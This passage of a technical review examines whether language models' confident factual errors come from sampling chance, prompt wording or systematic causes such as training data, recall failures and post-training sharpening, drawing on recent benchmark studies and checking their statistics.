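Ten identical answers in ten draws are good evidence that an error was not a fluke, since an answer with a probability below about 0.74 would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. Failing this test is much weaker evidence that an error was a fluke. An answer with a probability of 0.7 is the model's usual answer and appears at least six times in ten draws in about 85 per cent of trials, yet it almost always fails the test. Self-consistency, the share of draws that agree, is therefore more informative than a pass or fail. The number of errors tested also matters, because among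 1,000 errors with a probability of 0.7 each, about 28 would pass by chance.

The same selection problem arises when a benchmark uses only one wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put each question to about 20 models in several equivalent wordings, usually seven to ten. Sometimes a model failed on the benchmark's own wording but succeeded on most of the others, or the reverse. For the median model, this happened on 15.3 per cent of questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and 11.3 per cent in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Anyone who analysed those failures one by one would be explaining errors that the model doesn't usually make.

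### What greedy decoding leaves in place

Greedy decoding always produces the most probable token, so it turns every $p_i$ in the variance equation into 0 or 1. The prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance grows to equal all of $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$, so chance remains even though greedy decoding seems to remove it. Wang measured a milder version of this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise was prediction noise at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

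Greedy decoding also hides how close the choice was. If a model gives one name a probability of 0.41 and another 0.40, it will produce the first name every time. A small change to the prompt can reverse their order, and the model will then produce the other name every time. A high threshold excludes close choices under the prompt in use, but the model may still answer differently under another prompt. After the preamble about a school project, Gemma switched from "June Lockhart" to "Molly Parker" with a first-token probability of 0.89.

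Faghih and colleagues compared the two kinds of variation by giving four models about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and the arithmetic set GSM8K, with seven wordings of each question and five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. On TruthfulQA, two samples from the open model Qwen-3 8B differed 6.6 per cent of the time under one wording and 17.2 per cent under different wordings. The exception was a small Llama model on SimpleQA, which got only about 1 per cent of the questions right and so had little room to vary.

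Under greedy decoding, rewording the prompt changed the mark in up to 16.4 per cent of cases. Even repeated runs of an identical prompt differed in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent, because the software that runs the models isn't perfectly deterministic.

These figures count only changes between right and wrong answers, so they miss cases where a model replaces one false name with another, and they understate how much answers vary. Faghih and colleagues found that whether the median model's answer was marked right depended on the wording for 55 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, but for only 6 per cent of SimpleQA questions. The models failed most SimpleQA questions in every wording, so unlucky wording can't explain those failures.

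The prompt can also change how many confident errors a study counts. Huang and colleagues tested an instruction-tuned Mistral model on 22,267 questions with greedy decoding. They counted 1,630 confident errors with the model's usual chat format and 864 with a bare question-and-answer format. The parameters and questions were the same in both tests, so a count from one format is not a fixed property of the model.

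Newer models have the same weakness. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) separated the variance in marks due to differences between questions from the variance due to changes in the prompt, such as typos, extra spaces, added context and paraphrases. Changes that kept the meaning intact accounted for up to half of a model's variance. The researchers ran each prompt once, so this share includes any sampling noise and is an upper bound on the effect of the changes.

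The two commercial models in that study lost the most accuracy from typos and similar changes to words. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.5 percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks. Three of the six open models lost more from extra characters, such as spaces or quotation marks, at the start and end of the prompt than from changes to words. With paraphrases, Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points, while GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Carefully edited benchmark questions will contain few typos or stray characters, so the paraphrase results are more relevant here.

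Some variation between prompts is systematic. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model could supply each fact when given the passage leading up to it, then asked about the fact in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts in context, but without a reasoning step they failed to answer at least one form of the question reliably for 25 to 33 per cent.

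The failures were more common for obscure facts and for questions that reversed the order of the source. Because this pattern is regular, repeating the study with new questions should reproduce it. A reversed question is also a different question, not a rewording of the direct one. A model that always answers the direct form and always fails the reversed one has a predictable weakness, even if a benchmark's makers choose between the forms arbitrarily.

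### Prompt multiplicity

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) is the fullest study of how individual answers depend on the prompt. Earlier researchers had reworded the prompts of hallucination benchmarks, seen that accuracy hardly changed, and concluded that the results were stable. Ganesh and colleagues looked at each question separately. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when prompts with similar overall accuracy lead a model to give different answers to individual questions.

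Write $g_i(k)$ for the option that a model chooses on question $k$ under prompt $i$. For $n$ questions, the study defines ambiguity as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{i,j}\,\mathbb{1}\big[g_i(k)\neq g_j(k)\big]$$

This is the share of questions on which at least two of the prompts produce different choices. The study also defines self-consistency, but not as the share that agrees with the most common answer. For each question it is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice:

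$$SC_k = 1 - \Pr_{i,j}\big[g_i(k)\neq g_j(k)\big]$$

Ganesh and colleagues call a question "prompt-agnostic" if this value is at least 0.8, and "prompt-sensitive" otherwise. To be prompt-agnostic, a question must get the same answer under roughly nine prompts in ten. If a model picks one option under 18 of 20 prompts and another under the remaining two, the value is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and the question is prompt-agnostic. If the split is 17 to 3, the value is about 0.75, and the question is prompt-sensitive. Ganesh and colleagues call wrong answers to prompt-agnostic questions "prompt-agnostic errors" and count all answers to prompt-sensitive questions, including correct ones, as "randomness".

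The researchers tested 16 open models, released between 2021 and 2024, on eight benchmarks. Each model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, so no tokens were sampled. For TruthfulQA, the researchers put six example questions and answers before each question and shuffled the examples into 50 orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, they put the answer options in 20 orders. Wiki-FACTOR, which tests statements drawn from Wikipedia, has neither examples nor listed options, so they used ten automatic paraphrases instead.

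On Med-HALT, the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 averaged 34.8 per cent across the 20 orders, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, but the model changed its answer on 60.5 per cent of the questions. Accuracy can stay this steady because about as many answers become right as become wrong. Seven of the 16 models had a standard deviation below half a percentage point, and the largest standard deviation was 1.4 points. Ten models changed their answers on more than half of the questions.

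The poster by Ganesh and colleagues gives the example of a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. With the options in their default order, Llama3-8B and its instruction-tuned version both chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, so a standard benchmark would record the same error for both. When the order changed, Llama3-8B switched to ibuprofen and then to amoxicillin, but the instruction-tuned version kept choosing tetracycline.

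On TruthfulQA, by contrast, answers changed for between 14 and 23 per cent of questions, depending on the model, and most errors were prompt-agnostic. The instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, for instance, consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Results on Wiki-FACTOR fell between those on the other two sets.

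Ambiguity is a strict measure because a question counts if even one prompt changes the model's answer. If a model gave its usual answer with probability 0.97 under each of 20 prompts, about 46 per cent of questions would still show at least one change. TruthfulQA had more prompts but fewer changed answers, so the number of prompts doesn't explain the difference between the datasets. The difference may come partly from how the prompts were varied. Reordering the options can expose a preference for a particular position or letter, which reordering the examples does not.

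Errors can also be stable when the answer key is wrong or the question can't be answered. One of the prompt-agnostic errors from Med-HALT was a diagnosis for a child with a rash, but the question referred to a photograph that the dataset doesn't include.

Ganesh and colleagues also examined four scores that researchers use to detect hallucinations. The first measures how improbable the chosen option is, and the second measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. The third compares the model's internal representations of the question and the answer, and the fourth comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, the researchers averaged each score separately for correct and incorrect answers, then tested whether the two averages differed across models. They did the same for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive questions.

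The scores tracked consistency more reliably than correctness. They differed significantly with consistency in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but with correctness in only 6. On TruthfulQA, all four scores separated consistent answers from inconsistent ones, but none separated right answers from wrong ones. On each of the other two benchmarks, three of the four scores did separate right from wrong. The test compares averages, so a detector might do better on individual answers than these results suggest.

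All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Ganesh and colleagues avoided free answers because a second model would have to judge which answers match, and its mistakes would mix with the variation they wanted to measure. Closed-book recall has no options to shuffle, so the Med-HALT figures aren't an estimate of how often free answers change. The study also counted every answer, however confident the model was.

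### Confabulations and consistent falsehoods

The distinction between random and persistent errors predates this study. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used "confabulation" for a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even when given the same instructions. They distinguished these cases from consistent falsehoods, which a model may have learned from training data that repeats a common misconception.

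Semantic entropy was designed to find confabulations. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. They computed the entropy over the clusters, weighting each cluster by its probability. If seven of ten equally weighted answers name G12C and three name G12D, the entropy is $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$. If all ten name G12D, the entropy is zero, even though every answer is wrong.

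Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that confabulations were a principal category of error. This is some of the best evidence that chance matters, but it concerns errors in general. An error with high semantic entropy can count as confident only on a different measure, for example if the model states 95 per cent confidence in an answer that it gives half the time.

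Semantic entropy works much less well on questions that attract consistent falsehoods. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for it on TruthfulQA, not far above guessing. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy than right ones, but both averages were close to zero.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors that recur in every sample stay about as common or increase. Chance should therefore explain a smaller share of errors in large models than in the small models used in most of these experiments.

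### A gap too large for chance

Chance is a weaker explanation for large differences between models than for single errors. On their 22,267 questions, Huang and colleagues counted 97 confident errors from the base version of Mistral-7B and 1,366 from the instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests. Both models faced the same questions, so a paired comparison applies. The number of questions on which both made confident errors affects the result, but the noise is greatest if there were none. In that case the standard error of the difference in counts is

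$$\sqrt{97 + 1366 - \frac{(1366-97)^2}{22267}} \approx 37$$

The observed difference is 1,269, or about 34 standard errors. This assumes that the questions are independent. More than half come from PopQA, which builds its questions from 16 templates, so errors may cluster and the true standard error may be larger. Even if it were five times as large, the difference would be nearly seven standard errors.

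Random token choice can't explain the gap either, since Huang and colleagues used greedy decoding. The prompt affects the size of the gap, but even with the bare format, the instruction-tuned model made 864 errors, about nine times the base model's 97.

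## The case that the errors are systematic

The gap between the two versions of Mistral-7B is too large to be due to chance, and both were graded against the same answer key. Something in training must have made false answers the model's usual ones. Researchers have proposed three ways this could happen. A model may learn a falsehood from its training text. It may have stored the right fact but fail to produce it when asked. Or later training may sharpen its probabilities, so that a weak guess becomes a confident answer. More than one of these can contribute to the same error.

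### Falsehoods learned from text

Corrected official documents are a useful test because both the mistaken and the correct wording are on record. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a public training dataset of European Union law for passages the EU had later corrected. The dataset still held the mistaken wording for 1,989 of the 2,082 corrections the search could check (95.5 per cent). At least 124 corrected mistakes also appeared in a large collection of French and Italian web pages, mostly outside the EU's own sites.

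Gracia then put 59 questions, each with a different answer in the two versions, to five models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters. Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to one version, and 57 of those (45 per cent) gave the mistaken one. For instance, all five models answered that a certain test for plastics that touch food is not mandatory, which matches the original text of a 2011 regulation. The corrected text makes it mandatory.

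A coin toss between the two versions would produce about the same rate. The rate was only 32 per cent for corrections that didn't concern the scope of a rule, such as a changed figure or authority. Each model answered each question once and Gracia didn't measure confidence, so these errors may not be stable or confident.

The pattern across models is harder to attribute to random guessing. On three questions, all five models gave the mistaken version. If each model had erred independently at its own rate, the expected number of such questions would be about 0.015. The models may have learned from the same uncorrected text, or the mistaken version may be the more natural guess.

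Gracia also tested the link to training data directly, by comparing a model trained on legal text with the general model it came from. Gracia predicted that the legal model would favour the mistaken wording more often, by at least 5 percentage points. It favoured that wording in 53.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 54.6 per cent for the general model. The study therefore shows that uncorrected text is common in training data and that models sometimes give the uncorrected answer, but not that the uncorrected text causes those answers.

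A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions about invented entities, so that earlier learning could not interfere, and mixed false answers into the data. They called an error a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in its correct answers. Delusions rose steeply with the share of false data when the false answers mostly repeated one alternative, but rose more slowly, and in some conditions fell, when the false answers were scattered. Repetition of a single falsehood therefore seems to matter more for confident errors than the total amount of false data.

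Training text can also lead to a confident error without containing the falsehood. Some models had delusions even when the training data had no false answers. On average, a question that produced one of these delusions had 27 similar questions in the training data that shared one answer, and the models had apparently carried that answer over. Xu and colleagues removed the training questions most similar to the known delusions and trained again. The error rate fell from 6.8 to 3.8 per cent, and delusions fell from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers. The method might help less with errors that nobody has found yet, because the researchers used the known errors to choose what to remove.

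### Errors that survive a second question

Xu and colleagues also tested existing models for delusions on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For five open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, delusions made up 21 to 32 per cent of the errors on TriviaQA when token probability was the measure of confidence. When the models stated their confidence in words, the share was 28 to 92 per cent.

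The threshold adapts to each model, so "high confidence" is relative. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, about half of all errors would lie above the average for correct answers. The actual share is 21 to 32 per cent, so token probability does help to separate right answers from wrong ones, although many errors still have a confidence typical of correct answers.

When the researchers then asked the models to reconsider their answers, the models kept their delusions more often than their other errors. They were also less likely to decline to answer questions that had produced delusions, both when the prompt invited them to decline and after fine-tuning on examples with "I don't know" as the answer.

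This persistence can't rule out wrong keys, but another of the paper's experiments gives better evidence about them. When Llama-3.1-8B received 20 retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question, its accuracy rose from 69.3 to 88.2 per cent and delusions fell from 7.3 to 2.6 per cent of all answers. If wrong keys had caused most of the delusions, accurate passages would have supported the model's answers, and the benchmark would have kept marking those answers wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply where the passages repeat the key's mistake.

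### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can give a false answer even though it has learned the true one. Calderon and colleagues treated a fact as stored if a model could supply it in context. They sampled eight responses to every prompt and counted the fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on each of their four questions about it. A single unlucky response therefore can't account for a recall failure.

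Obscure facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones, but much less likely to be recalled. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-visited fifth. Without a reasoning step, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the stored popular facts and 63.3 per cent of the stored obscure ones. Models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but about as well or better when they could choose from options.

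Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that reasoning models had otherwise failed to recall. It recovered far fewer of the facts that the models hadn't stored, which supports the view that the facts in the first group were in the parameters. Even with reasoning, the leading models failed to recall 11 to 12 per cent of all the facts.

A recall failure explains why a model doesn't give the right answer, but not why it gives a particular wrong one. A model could give eight different wrong answers in eight attempts and still count as failing to recall the fact. Calderon and colleagues also didn't measure confidence.

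Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, did measure both knowledge and confidence. They sorted errors into a grid:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model can give the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model can't give the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

The researchers tested three open models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters. As in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, they collected six answers to each question using a plain prompt. They treated a fact as known if all six answers matched the key and unknown if none did. Few questions fell in between. They then asked the known questions again with other prompts, including ordinary requests, personas and instructions to be accurate. The models' answers didn't match the key on 4 to 14 per cent of these questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's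 national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

Further tests used realistic prompts and included instruction-tuned versions of the models. The models made 9 to 43 per cent of their errors on known facts with high certainty, depending on the model, the question set and the measure of certainty. These high-certainty errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors on known facts.

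A wrong key is less likely to explain these errors, since the model had matched the key six times out of six. But an ambiguous question can pass the same filter, as "who played the mom on lost in space?" did in the earlier study. Wrong keys are more likely to affect the bottom row of the grid. If a model always gives a true answer that doesn't match the key, the test counts the fact as unknown and the confident answer as an uninformed guess.

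Simhi and colleagues checked the division between known and unknown facts by altering the models' internal activations to resemble those that accompany correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known facts, but only 5 to 7 per cent of those on unknown facts. The difference suggests that the models had stored more of the facts classed as known, although most errors remained in both groups.

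### How post-training raises confidence

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. In their main results, post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. Most of these errors recurred when the researchers sampled new answers, and their human audit confirmed nearly all of them as errors.

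The paper also breaks its results down by question set for four of the five pairs. The two sets of counts should agree, but they don't:

| Model | Confident errors before and after tuning, main results | Ratio | Same counts, added up from the breakdown | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1 | 63 → 1,630 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4 | 92 → 924 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7 | 23 → 672 | 29.2 |
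| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0 | not given | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8 | 113 → 1,130 | 10.0 |

The paper's results on further training include a third figure for Mistral-7B, 1,615, labeled as the "unaligned base model". This is so close to 1,630 that it probably belongs to the instruction-tuned model from which that training started. If the label were right, instruction tuning would have caused almost no increase.

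The accuracies also conflict. In the main results, tuning lowers Mistral-7B's overall accuracy from 52.3 to 41.6 per cent. In the breakdown, tuning raises its accuracy from 28.5 to 38.2 per cent on PopQA and from 45.1 to 59.6 per cent on TriviaQA. No weighted average of 28.5 and 45.1 can equal 52.3, which is higher than both. Weighting the breakdown by the number of questions gives an overall accuracy of 35.8 per cent before tuning and 47.6 per cent after.

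These conflicts make the individual ratios unreliable. Qwen3-8B, for example, has the largest increase in one set of counts and one of the two smallest in the other. The paper also can't establish whether tuning made the models more or less accurate. The direction of the main finding is more reliable, because both sets of counts show at least a tenfold increase for every pair they cover. But both sets come from the same research group and may share mistakes, so the size of the effect needs independent replication.

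Tuning also increased the number of confident correct answers. In the main results, the benchmark marked 2.6 to 3.9 per cent of the base models' confident answers wrong, compared with 10.5 to 25.6 per cent for the tuned models. If 3 per cent of the answer keys were wrong, those mistakes could account for most of the base models' confident errors but only a minority of the tuned models'.

Part of the increase comes from the chat format, the markers that show a tuned model where the user's turn begins and ends. Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models with and without it:

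| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Share of the increase that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |

Without the format, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The paper concludes that changes to the models' parameters account for most of the increase. By its own counts, though, removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral and more than half for the other two models. A difference in prompts also confounds the comparison. The paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but its appendix shows that the base models received an instruction and two example answers, while the tuned models received only the question. Examples show a model what form an answer should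 take, which can change the token probabilities.

Other experiments also suggest that the errors are systematic. In *HACK*, about 20 per cent of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about 20 per cent of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Huang and colleagues also followed Llama-3.1-8B through Tülu 3, a post-training process whose stages are public. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on preferences and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The average answer stayed at about three tokens, so a change in length can't explain the rise.

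Preference training could sharpen probabilities because of the way it scores pairs of answers. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the loss for a preferred answer and a rejected one is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The derivative is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so increasing $\Delta$ always lowers the loss. This holds even when the model has no stored fact to support the preference.

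To test this explanation, the researchers capped the gap. After eight passes over the preference data, a Mistral model made 2,409 confident errors with standard training and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, the cap reduced them by only 2.4 per cent. Prolonged preference training can therefore create confident errors, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused most of the original increase.

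Sharpening also doesn't determine which answer the model becomes confident in. When models made confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked about fifth or sixth in probability, so the model had some access to it. On PopQA, which covers more obscure facts, the median rank was 16 for Qwen3-8B and 42 for Mistral-7B. Those errors look more like missing knowledge, at least in models of this size.

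### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give a more general account of why models guess. They first show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Take a collection that is half true statements and half random but plausible falsehoods, and use the model's probabilities to sort them. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share that the model sorts wrongly, the rate at which it generates false statements satisfies

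$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

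Their second argument concerns grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores at least as well as declining to answer. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing.

If the argument about base models is right, their errors should vary. A calibrated model that hasn't learned a birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so repeated attempts produce different ones, each with low confidence. This fits the paper's opening example, in which DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. When asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, it was also wrong in all ten attempts, answering sometimes 2 and sometimes 3.

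The argument about grading also implies that errors will be stable. Suppose a model has three candidate answers, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of being right. It scores $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$ points on average if it picks among them in those proportions, and 0.40 if it always gives the first. Training that rewards only right answers therefore favours always giving the best guess. The model's probability of giving that answer can approach 1 while the answer's chance of being right stays at 0.4. This would turn a base model's varied errors into the confident ones that Huang and colleagues counted after tuning.

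### Evidence from frontier models

Most direct measurements of confident errors come from small open models, partly because many measures need token probabilities that commercial models may not provide. The models in Huang and colleagues' main comparison have at most 14 billion parameters. Those in *HACK* have at most 9 billion, apart from one check on a 27-billion-parameter model that found similar certainty. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters to decline questions on which their token probabilities were low. They report that the models still answered 36 per cent of all questions wrongly and too confidently for the method to catch, though larger models may do better.

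The evidence that frontier models fail to use stored facts is better than the evidence that they are confident in the resulting errors. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 without web search. Each of 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for Gemini with little reasoning to 37.2 per cent for DeepSeek with none. More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9 to 6.2 per cent, but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8 to 10.3 per cent.

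The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. Depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, 36 to 80 per cent of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight setups made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4 per cent. If the answer keys had contradicted the profiles, the errors would have continued, so such contradictions can explain few of the original errors.

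Hu and colleagues attribute these failures to strong associations from training that override the deciding fact. A simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the results, because every setup made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Chance may still account for some errors, because the main results use one answer per question, and a model that is unsure between two names will pick the wrong one about half the time. The researchers tested uncertainty signals only on Llama-3.1-8B, where semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

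## Whether the same wrong answer returns under new samples and new prompts

Hu and colleagues took one answer per question from each frontier model, so their results can't show which errors the models would repeat. Other researchers have asked models the same question more than once, either by sampling a new answer to the same prompt or by changing the prompt.

### Resampling with the same prompt

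Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question on which an instruction-tuned model had made a confident error, using a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 (top-p limits which tokens the model may draw). They report that the same false answer returned for 68.4 per cent of the errors, and conclude that the errors are stable features of the models rather than accidents of sampling.

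Part of this result follows from how the errors were selected. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable next tokens, adding them in order of probability until their total reaches the chosen value. With top-p at 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one left, so the model has to produce it. The selected errors all had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95 per token. An answer of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$, so ten unrestricted draws would all produce it only about 8 per cent of the time. With top-p at 0.9, all ten draws are certain to produce it.

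An answer can still vary if its high average hides one uncertain token. In an answer of $T$ tokens, that token's probability can be as low as $0.95^T$, which is 0.90 for two tokens and 0.86 for three. Answers of one or two tokens therefore have to repeat. Low temperatures strengthen the effect, because a temperature of $\tau$ changes each probability $p_i$ to

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

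At a temperature of 0.7, the probability of a token with only one alternative rises from 0.86 to 0.93, which is above the cut-off. Software usually adjusts for temperature before it applies the cut-off. When it does, three-token answers must also repeat, and only longer answers that contain an uncertain token can change.

An appendix to the paper gives the share of errors that persisted at several settings, based on 1,000 confident errors from two models:

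| Temperature | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% |
| 0.7, listed with top-p 0.9 | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% |

The headline figure of 68.4 per cent is therefore Mistral's result at a temperature of 0.7, and the rate in the row listing the cut-off is 67.8 per cent. A cut-off can only remove alternatives to the most probable token, so it should have raised the rate, and by a lot for short answers, but the reported rates hardly differ. Perhaps the cut-off applied in every row, or the answers that changed were long ones with an uncertain token. Until someone repeats the test, the figures are weak evidence of how much the cut-off contributed.

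The meaning of the percentages is also unclear, because Huang and colleagues describe them both as the share of errors that came back identically and as the share of new answers that matched the old one. The results at a temperature of 1 seem to favour the first reading. At that setting, the chance that one draw repeats an answer is at least the answer's full probability, which is 0.79 or more for a confident answer of 4.5 tokens. If only 44 per cent of draws had repeated the answer, a typical answer would have to be at least 16 tokens long. If instead 44 per cent of errors came back in all ten draws, a typical answer's full probability would be about 0.92, which is plausible.

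On that reading, nearly half of the confident errors appeared in all ten samples when answers were sampled at the models' own probabilities. Most of the others were probably still the model's usual answer, which can easily be missing from one sample in ten. But for short answers, the confidence threshold had already ensured most of this repetition.

Models repeat confident correct answers about as reliably as confident errors. Huang and colleagues took 500 of each from two models and tried to separate them by how consistently the model repeated them. The AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, hardly better than guessing. Voting over repeated samples removed only 22 of 324 confident errors by an instruction-tuned Llama model.

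The answer in the key rarely appeared in the new samples. For Mistral, the reported rate was 7.1 per cent at a temperature of 0.7 and 12.4 per cent at a temperature of 1. This could mean that the model lacks the fact or can't recall it. A wrong key would explain the result equally well, because a model that has learned the true answer will seldom give the false one in the key.

A cleaner test would sample without a cut-off and include errors not selected for confidence. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* while studying how models learn from failed attempts. They had two small open models try each problem up to 24 times, and sampled Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off. On short programming problems, 77.3 per cent of Qwen's failed attempts produced exactly the same faulty output as an earlier attempt at the same problem. On mathematics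 problems, 47 per cent of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer.

These rates are high partly because each attempt could match any of the earlier ones. A model that picked at random between two wrong answers would soon match an earlier attempt every time, although neither answer would be stable. Chen and colleagues also showed the models their previous answer. When they added feedback, such as saying that the answer was wrong, the models repeated a wrong answer 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent without feedback. So models repeat some wrong answers in new samples, even after feedback. But these problems require calculation or code, and the rates for factual recall could be quite different.

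### The same questions with other people's prompts

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) combined repeated sampling with changes of prompt on a larger scale. Its 53 "runners" were students on a graduate computer science course who each wrote their own prompts. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, on two sets of hard problems. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME is a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Each runner drew 50 answers to every assigned question at a temperature of 1, for a total of 265,000 answers.

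Ding measured confidence by self-consistency, the share of the 50 answers that agreed with the most common one. A result counted as confidently wrong if self-consistency was at least 0.8 and at most 30 per cent of the answers were correct, so at least 40 of the 50 answers had to agree on the same wrong option. If a model had a probability of one half of choosing that option, it would do so 40 or more times in only about one of every 80,000 sets of 50 answers. Sampling noise is therefore a very poor explanation for any single result.

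GPT-4.1's answers agreed at this level in 77 per cent of its GPQA results, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement results were wrong. The model was confidently wrong for every runner who asked on 28 per cent of the questions, and for at least one runner on 50 per cent. The smaller models were confidently wrong for every runner on 8 to 15 per cent of questions. Their answers were also less consistent, so they had fewer high-agreement results, whether right or wrong.

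An average of only 2.5 runners tested a model on each question, so "every runner" refers to few people. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 18 runners tested 25 questions each. If they drew these at random from the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, about a quarter of the questions they covered would have gone to a single runner, and for those questions "every runner" means the same as "at least one".

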